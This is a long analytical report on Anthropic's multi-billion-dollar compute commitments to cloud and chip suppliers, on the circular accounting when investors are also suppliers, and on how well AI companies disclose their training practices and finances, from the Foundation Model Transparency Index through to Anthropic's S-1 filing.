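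But SpaceX cannot count on the full $120.5 billion. Either side can leave one agreement after January 2027 and the other after March 2027, with 90 days' notice. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that Anthropic could be out of both by the end of May 2027. It would then pay SpaceX less than $16 billion in 2027.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put SpaceX's cost of building a gigawatt at about $50 billion. At $30 billion to $50 billion a year, SpaceX would need 12 to 20 months of rent to recover that, before paying for electricity and staff. It therefore needs Anthropic to stay longer than its contracts require, or another customer at similar prices.

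Leaving the SpaceX contracts may not be easy for Anthropic either. Cape Fear Advisors points out that Anthropic could end them before the replacement capacity arrives, and that much of that capacity still depends on other companies' financing, buildings or approvals.

### Smaller cloud companies

For smaller suppliers, one contract with Anthropic can outweigh the rest of the business. Akamai, best known for delivering web content, has a seven-year agreement worth about $11.6 billion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compare the average yearly value of such commitments with each supplier's revenue:

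| Supplier | Anthropic's yearly commitment as a share of the supplier's revenue |
|---|---|
| Nscale | about 2,300% |
| SpaceX | 63% |
| Broadcom | 39% |
| Akamai | 39% |
| Alphabet | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 2.1% |
| Amazon | 1.5% |

The comparison sets future payments against past revenue, so it exaggerates how dependent a supplier is when its other sales are also growing. This matters little for Nscale, because its contract is about 23 times its revenue and it is in effect building a new company around its customer.

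Forkast also lists a six-year, $10 billion deal with Volta Infra for 133 megawatts in Norway. That is about $12.5 billion per gigawatt per year, close to the usual rent. Anthropic therefore seems to pay smaller companies ordinary prices for long contracts, and very high prices only for compute it needs immediately.

### When an investor is also a supplier

Amazon and Google each own part of Anthropic, sell it computing capacity, resell its models and buy those models for their own use. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March 2026, and may provide up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets certain conditions. Amazon bought about $5 billion under its April agreement, and may provide up to $15 billion more on conditions that depend partly on how much computing capacity comes into use under its contracts with Anthropic. By Forlini's figures, Broadcom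 could provide another $42 billion.

An example shows how this can affect a supplier's accounts. Suppose Amazon buys $5 billion of new Anthropic shares, Anthropic spends all of that money on AWS, and Amazon spends $3 billion to provide the computing. Other investors later pay 50% more per share than Amazon did.

| Step | Amazon's cash | Amazon's pre-tax profit |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon buys the shares | −$5 billion | no change |
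| Anthropic pays AWS for computing | +$5 billion | +$5 billion |
| Amazon pays for chips, power and staff | −$3 billion | −$3 billion |
| Anthropic's share price rises 50% | no change | +$2.5 billion |
| **Total** | **−$3 billion** | **+$4.5 billion** |

Amazon reports $5 billion of cloud revenue and $4.5 billion of profit, although it has $3 billion less cash and no outside customer has bought anything. The profit is real in that Amazon owns Anthropic shares worth $7.5 billion, but it will last only if Anthropic eventually sells enough to justify the share price.

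None of the $5 billion counts as revenue for Anthropic, because it came from selling shares. This loop can therefore make Amazon's cloud business look stronger than it is, but it does not inflate Anthropic's $30 billion run rate. Suppliers' purchases of Claude do count as revenue, though no single customer accounted for more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

Sales to outside customers add to the money circulating between Anthropic and its suppliers. When a business buys $100 of Claude through AWS, Amazon keeps about $16. If the model runs on AWS, Anthropic also pays Amazon about $15 for computing, based on Anthropic's average computing cost in the first half of 2026, so Amazon receives about $31 in total.

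Anthropic also owes Amazon $6.2 billion on old interest-free loans. These have not been converted into shares because that would have taken Amazon above a 12% limit on its ownership. When the loans fall due, Amazon can deduct the debt from money it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial contracts, rather than collect it in cash.

Anthropic's operations generated cash in the first nine months of 2026 even after it had paid for compute, so it could pay its cloud suppliers without the $15 billion that two of them, Google and Amazon, invested in the spring. That money would have covered about 80% of its compute bill for those nine months. In the same months of 2025, its operations used up cash, so investors' money mattered more.

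Supplier financing also covers only a small part of what Anthropic has committed to spend. Google and Amazon's $15 billion is about 6% of the minimum of $231 billion that Anthropic must spend with them. Even if all three suppliers provided the full $77 billion of further financing, that would cover less than a tenth of Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments.

Ehsan is right that nobody can tell how much Anthropic would have bought from these companies if they had not invested in it. It might have needed just as much compute and bought it from other suppliers. That would have hurt AWS's growth, but total demand for chips would have been about the same.

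### Amazon's gain and Alphabet's loss

Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of pre-tax "other income" for the second quarter, primarily from its investments in Anthropic. Its operating income, the profit from retail, cloud and its other businesses, was $27.5 billion.

Amazon's net income more than tripled from a year earlier, to $62.6 billion. Without the gain, it would have risen by about a sixth, to roughly $21 billion, assuming the same tax rate. A reader who saw only the headline profit could easily have thought Amazon's businesses did much better that quarter than they did.

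Amazon's gain came from the jump in Anthropic's valuation between February and May, and Amazon received no cash from it. Faster revenue growth presumably persuaded investors to pay the higher price, so the April run rate indirectly affected Amazon's profit.

By the end of September, Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at $238.7 billion, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon. Cape Fear Advisors found that $146.2 billion of this was convertible notes. Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion in its accounts for that date. Amazon and Anthropic use different methods, but the $15.7 billion gap shows how uncertain such values were before the shares had a market price.

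Amazon's filing implies that its notes and preferred shares together correspond to about 3.5 billion ordinary shares. They would be worth about $289 billion at November's offering price of $83 a share. If the shares end the year near that price, Amazon could report another gain of around $50 billion in the fourth quarter.

Such holdings can also reduce profit. Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on equity securities in the third quarter, which ended its run of beating analysts' profit forecasts, as Ehsan reported. The loss probably came from Alphabet's stakes in companies other than Anthropic, since Anthropic's own accounts record a rise in its valuation that quarter and Amazon reported no loss on its Anthropic shares.

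### Did the revenue justify the spending on chips?

Optimists can point out that Anthropic's revenue exceeded its compute costs in each of the first three quarters of 2026. Supply was also short. In September, Tan told analysts that Broadcom could "ship significantly more", but he worried about whether customers would have data centers ready in time (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*).

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues simulate a gigawatt of recent Nvidia chips used only to serve AI models at the prices Anthropic and OpenAI charge developers. They estimate that the chips would bring in over $100 billion a year and cost about $12 billion to rent. That is more than $8 of revenue per dollar of compute, compared with the $1.72 Anthropic earned in the third quarter. Research presumably accounts for much of the difference, because it uses a large share of Anthropic's chips and brings in no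 revenue directly. Discounts and idle capacity would also reduce the real figure. The simulation shows why an AI company might pay SpaceX's prices for a few months, but it is a poor estimate of what the whole industry can earn.

Across the industry, spending far exceeds revenue. Blockworks' *Friday Charts* cites an estimate of about $120 billion in annualized revenue from AI language models, with Anthropic earning by far the most. It puts capital spending by large and small cloud companies at $2 trillion by the end of 2026.

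Epoch AI's cost model assumes that data center owners have to recover about 24% of their server spending and 13% of their building spending each year. Even at 13% for everything, the $2 trillion total would require $260 billion a year, more than twice the revenue from language models. This comparison overstates the problem, since cloud companies also use these data centers for other services. But Anthropic's growth alone could not justify spending on this scale.

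The suppliers' dependence on Anthropic is also very uneven. If Anthropic failed or cut its spending to the minimum, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft would lose a few percent of their revenue at most. They have more at stake in investments and future contracts. Amazon would lose much of a $238.7 billion investment, and Anthropic's minimum spending makes up about 19% of the $578 billion in future business that AWS has under contract.

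Broadcom, SpaceX, Akamai and Nscale would be hurt much more, because they would lose a large part of their revenue or expected revenue. Broadcom would also have to keep its promise to lenders at the same time. There are few other customers they might turn to, and one of the largest is OpenAI, whose annualized revenue, calculated by its usual method, was well below the $70 billion reported in September.

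Anthropic is in a stronger position than most of its suppliers. It runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and Forlini reports that the company spent years building software to move work among them. If one supplier raises its prices or delivers late, Anthropic can shift some work to another, though its minimum payments limit how much it saves. But the company warned in the S-1 that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it and could "prioritize their own compute needs" when chips are scarce. The Anthropic Direct leases are partly meant to reduce that risk, and also move some of Anthropic's future spending from the big cloud companies to Broadcom and the firms that build data centers.

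## The Axios warning and what AI companies disclose

Three weeks after Anthropic announced its $30 billion run rate, the news site Axios reported that growth alongside a warning that AI companies were becoming more secretive. The warning relied on a transparency index whose average score had fallen from 58 to 40. About two-thirds of that fall came from a change in which companies the researchers scored. Since then, securities law has required Anthropic to disclose far more about its finances, but much about how it trains its models remains secret.

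### What the column argued

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column of April 29, 2026, headlined "We've been warned", listed six facts about AI from the previous 60 days. One was the growth of AI revenue, with Anthropic's rise from $1 billion to $30 billion as the example. Another was that AI companies "are growing less transparent as models grow more powerful", to which Axios added that the federal government "requires zero transparency". The other four were:

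- Anthropic had built a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered too dangerous for general release.
- AI was writing much of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI.
- Public resentment of AI was growing, and attackers had twice targeted Sam Altman's home.
- Software companies had lost $2 trillion in stock market value.

Axios listed growth and secrecy separately, and linked secrecy to the power of the models, not to revenue. It came closest to connecting growth and secrecy in its conclusion, that the technology's growth, power and risk "have outrun the public's understanding". The public's understanding could fall behind even if companies disclosed as much as they ever had.

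The column's revenue figures match Anthropic's. But Axios dropped the word "annualized" from the count of million-dollar customers, and it repeated the claim that no company in any era had grown this fast, which is doubtful given the growth of Moderna and Nvidia.

The evidence on secrecy is weaker. Axios quotes Stanford's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, as finding that the most capable models "are now the least transparent". Lynch (2026) writes "among the least transparent" in Stanford's own summary, *Inside the AI Index*. The fall from 58 to 40 comes from a different project, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities published in December 2025, well outside the 60 days.

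The index covers each company's main model as of May 2025. For Anthropic that was Claude 4, and the company's run rate was then about $3 billion. The index therefore can't show whether Anthropic became more or less open as its run rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion.

### How the index is scored

A foundation model is a large AI model, such as Claude, that can be used to build many products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions worth one point each.

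| Part of the index | Questions | Examples | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the model | 34 | Training data, compute, energy, cost | 9.2 |
| The model itself | 30 | Size and design, abilities, risks, safety tests | 13.8 |
| Use of the model | 36 | Amount of use, largest customers, usage rules | 17.8 |

Each company could write a report answering the questions. If it declined, the researchers could write one from public information. Two researchers independently scored every answer and agreed 89% of the time. Each company then saw its draft score and could correct it or disclose something new, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

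So the score depends partly on how much effort a company puts into the process. It is also a poor measure of conduct, since most questions cover only whether a company has disclosed something. A company that reported very high energy use would earn the same point as one that reported very low use.

### Why the average fell

The 2025 average was 40.69, which Stanford's pages give as either 40 or 41. The previous edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, covered 14 companies, only nine of which were still in the index a year later. The group averages below were calculated from the published scores.

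| Companies | 2024 average | 2025 average |
|---|---|---|
| Nine scored in both years | about 55 | 49 |
| Five scored only in 2024 | about 63 | not scored |
| Four scored only in 2025 | not scored | 21.5 |
| All companies | 58 | 41 |

The average score of the nine companies scored in both years fell by only 5 or 6 points. The rest of the 17-point drop came from removing five companies with fairly high scores and adding four with very low ones: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI.

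But the average for the nine hides large changes in both directions. IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16. The other seven lost about 14 points on average, with the biggest falls at Mistral (37 points) and Meta (29).

Most of the questions also changed. Of the 100 in the 2025 edition, 55 were new, 36 were revised and nine stayed the same. Some became harder. A company could once earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but now it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the researchers' own summary, mentions the new criteria in the same sentence as the falling average, but Axios and Lynch both leave them out.

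Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. Companies that did not write their own reports scored about half as high as those that did. This is partly because companies can disclose information that outsiders could not find, but those that decline may also be more secretive to begin with.

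Some of the decline is real, because several companies stopped answering certain questions. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named none in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much data it trained on. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its main model. These cases support Axios' point that companies were becoming less open, but the fall from 58 to 40 greatly exaggerates how much the same companies changed.

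### Do powerful models or fast growth bring secrecy?

The claim about the most capable models is best supported for training compute. Wan and colleagues found that companies disclosed the least about the models that outsiders think used the most compute. The pattern is weaker in total scores. The researchers included xAI and Anthropic because both were at the technical frontier, yet xAI scored 14 and Anthropic 46. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, tied with xAI for last place.

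The index gives even less support to the idea that revenue growth causes secrecy. Six companies appear in all three editions:

| Company | Change in score, 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | +41 |
| Amazon | +27 |
| Anthropic | +10 |
| Google | +1 |
| OpenAI | −13 |
| Meta | −23 |

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million for all of 2023 and several times that every month by the summer of 2025. The company's score rose over the same period. The comparison is rough because the questions changed, and six companies are too few to establish a pattern in either direction.

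There are still good reasons to expect commercial success to make companies more secretive. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that companies may hide their compute use because they see it as a competitive advantage.

Selling mainly to businesses, by contrast, seems to encourage disclosure. The four companies that did so averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for the seven that served both businesses and consumers. A business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has more reason to ask about them. The researchers put Anthropic in the mixed group because it also has a consumer app, but most of its revenue comes from businesses. Its customers may therefore have more power than most to demand disclosure.

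### Anthropic's score and its gaps

Anthropic scored 46 points, down 5 from 2024, and ranked fourth of the 13 companies, behind IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66). Anthropic wrote its own report in 2024 but had the researchers write it in 2025, which may account for some of the drop, though its staff worked with them extensively once the draft was ready.

The main gap in Anthropic's disclosure is how it builds its models. It earned three of the 34 points in that part of the index, all for describing how it acquires data. It earned none for the compute and energy used in training or for the size and makeup of its training data. It answered 27 questions by saying the information was "proprietary", and those account for half of the points it missed.

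Anthropic did much better on how people use its models. It earned full marks for its rules on what Claude should do, its rules for users, and the safeguards it offers to customers. The researchers also called it a leader in disclosing how people use AI, because it had published an analysis of one million conversations with Claude.

Two of the index's questions, on how much people use a model and how much it cost to build, are directly relevant to the revenue figures. No company published detailed usage figures. Only IBM and Writer disclosed what their models cost to build, about $10 million for IBM's and $7 million to $8 million for Writer's. Those models presumably cost far less than Claude, so the figures are of little use for estimating Anthropic's costs.

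The December 2025 edition still appears to be the latest. Newer evidence suggests that training remains the most secretive area. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable models that anyone can download and found that none came with full details of the training data. Ritchie's *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (December 2026) asked AI companies to start by publishing how much compute they use to train each model, and quoted Dario Amodei's statement from September that "the public deserves to know what is going on".

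Anthropic publishes model cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns these documents into trading cards, covers at least seven recent Claude models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. But model cards often leave out basic facts. Wan and colleagues found that they generally describe what goes into and comes out of a model and treat the rest as a black box.

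### Was there really no duty to disclose?

Axios was right that in April 2026 no federal law required AI developers to publish information about how they trained or tested their models. But its claim that there were "no meaningful requirements to disclose details of how models are trained" is harder to defend, because California and the European Union already had some.

| Rule | Status in April 2026 | What companies had to publish |
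|---|---|---|
| Federal law on AI models | None | Nothing |
| California's frontier AI law | In force since January 2026 | How they manage catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model |
| California's training data law | In force since January 2026 | A summary of the data used in training |
| EU AI Act | In force for new models since August 2025, without penalties yet | A summary of the data used in training |
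| Federal securities law | Did not yet require Anthropic to publish accounts | Accounts and business risks, if listed on a stock market |

How much this weakens Axios' claim depends on what counts as "meaningful". An outside researcher would need much more than a summary of training data to check how a company built its model. Wan and colleagues, one of whom helped write the EU's code of practice for AI developers, say the EU law requires little public disclosure. Most of the documentation goes to regulators and business customers. Wan and colleagues do expect the data summaries to raise scores in future editions of the index.

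Anthropic's growth increased its duty to disclose under California's frontier AI law, which places its strictest requirements on developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Anthropic passed that threshold in 2025, when its revenue rose to $4.6 billion from $386 million the year before.

The main change in Europe since April is that regulators can impose fines. Wan and colleagues say penalties take effect on August 2, 2026. Anthropic has signed the code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the law. The code encourages companies to consider publishing more of their documentation but cannot force them to.

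The administration still opposed international AI rules in September. *AI oversight emerges as labs ask, Washington resists* (Linford, 2026) reports that White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the US "totally rejects" them, while the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for them. The administration could oppose global rules and still require companies to disclose information at home. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was the main author of the administration's AI plan, has called for transparency measures as a common-sense part of regulation.

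### What the S-1 added

Securities law brought the biggest change in what Anthropic disclosed. In April outsiders had a run rate and a count of large customers. By November the S-1 had added quarterly revenue, compute costs, cash, customer retention and a schedule of future commitments.

Fried also reports from the filing that half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, though these payments make up less than 0.1% of their total expenses. She puts Anthropic's revenue per employee at $6.6 million, close to Nvidia's $7.2 million.

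The S-1 seems to have added less about the models, and readers disagree about how frankly Anthropic describes their dangers in it. Fried writes that Anthropic wants every investor to know that AI poses "existential risks" to humanity. Mowshowitz found only brief mentions of such risks and thought the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". According to Rijo, Anthropic added text on AI safety in its amendment a week later.

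### What Strauss and O'Reilly say is still missing

Ilan Strauss and Tim O'Reilly run the AI Disclosures Project, which studies what AI companies make public. On November 3, the day after that amendment, Strauss and O'Reilly urged the SEC to ask Anthropic for more information.

They object that Anthropic does not say how much it pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft, or how much it earns through each of their marketplaces, although the marketplaces together bring in 44% of its revenue. Anthropic had also not filed its contracts to buy compute from the three companies. SEC rules generally require a company to file any contract its business substantially depends on.

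This criticism is strong, but outsiders do have some information. Sean gives the minimum Anthropic will spend with each of the three cloud companies in the coming years. Those minimums don't show what Anthropic paid last quarter or what share of each sale the cloud companies kept.

Anthropic did file other contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found 33 exhibits attached to the S-1, including the terms of Google's and Amazon's investments. The exhibits show that Google can tie some of its funding to revenue targets. Because this gives Anthropic another reason to want high revenue, investors have more reason to ask exactly how it counts sales.

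Keeping prices and delivery terms secret is a weak reason for Anthropic to leave out a whole contract, because SEC rules often allow companies to redact sensitive terms in the contracts they file. Its wish for secrecy is still understandable, since its suppliers also compete with each other and with Anthropic.

### Tokens and idle chips

Strauss and O'Reilly also want figures that existing rules do not clearly require:

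- how many tokens Anthropic's models process for customers
- how much revenue each token brings in, and how much it costs to produce
- how much of the compute Anthropic has contracted for is available and in use

Token counts would show how much of Anthropic's revenue growth came from usage and how much from changes in price. Revenue rose 47% in the third quarter of 2026. If the average price per token stayed the same, customers used 47% more tokens. If the price fell by 20%, they used about 84% more, and Anthropic had to process many more tokens for the same revenue, which is profitable only if its cost per token is falling too.

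Figures on capacity would help explain Anthropic's costs. Strauss and O'Reilly compare the company to an airline that must pay for its planes whether or not the seats are full. In the third quarter, Anthropic's compute costs rose 77%, much faster than its revenue. Expensive short-term compute was one cause, but some chips may also have been idle, or Anthropic may have used more of them for research. Idle chips would suggest weak demand, while more research could lead to better models and higher sales later.

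They point out that the SEC already requires oil and gas producers to report how much they produce, their average sale price and their average production cost, all under common definitions. They want the same for AI, starting with a common definition of a token.

Tokens vary more than barrels of oil do. A token from a large model can cost many times as much to produce as one from a small model. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so a company could report more tokens without doing more work. Anthropic would therefore have to report figures for each model or group of models, which would reveal a lot about its costs to competitors. Even so, a quarterly total calculated the same way each time would help investors follow one company over time.

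Strauss and O'Reilly raise a further problem that will make future profits harder to compare with those of 2026. Anthropic used to buy most of its compute as a service and recorded the expense as capacity became available. It is now leasing equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with Broadcom. Accounting rules treat these leases more like investments in equipment. (The total is higher than the $125.2 billion in rent on the Anthropic Direct leases, probably because it includes interest. The difference would correspond to a rate of about 9% a year.)

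They argue that disclosure matters more at Anthropic because ordinary shareholders have little control. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, so shareholders unhappy with Anthropic's disclosures can sell their shares but cannot outvote the founders. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, chooses a majority of the board.

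Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to Strauss and O'Reilly, possibly in part because US securities rules limit what a company can say while it is selling shares. The SEC allowed the sale to go ahead about two weeks after their article, but that doesn't mean it considered the missing information unimportant. The SEC's letters to Anthropic, once public, should show whether it asked for any of that information.
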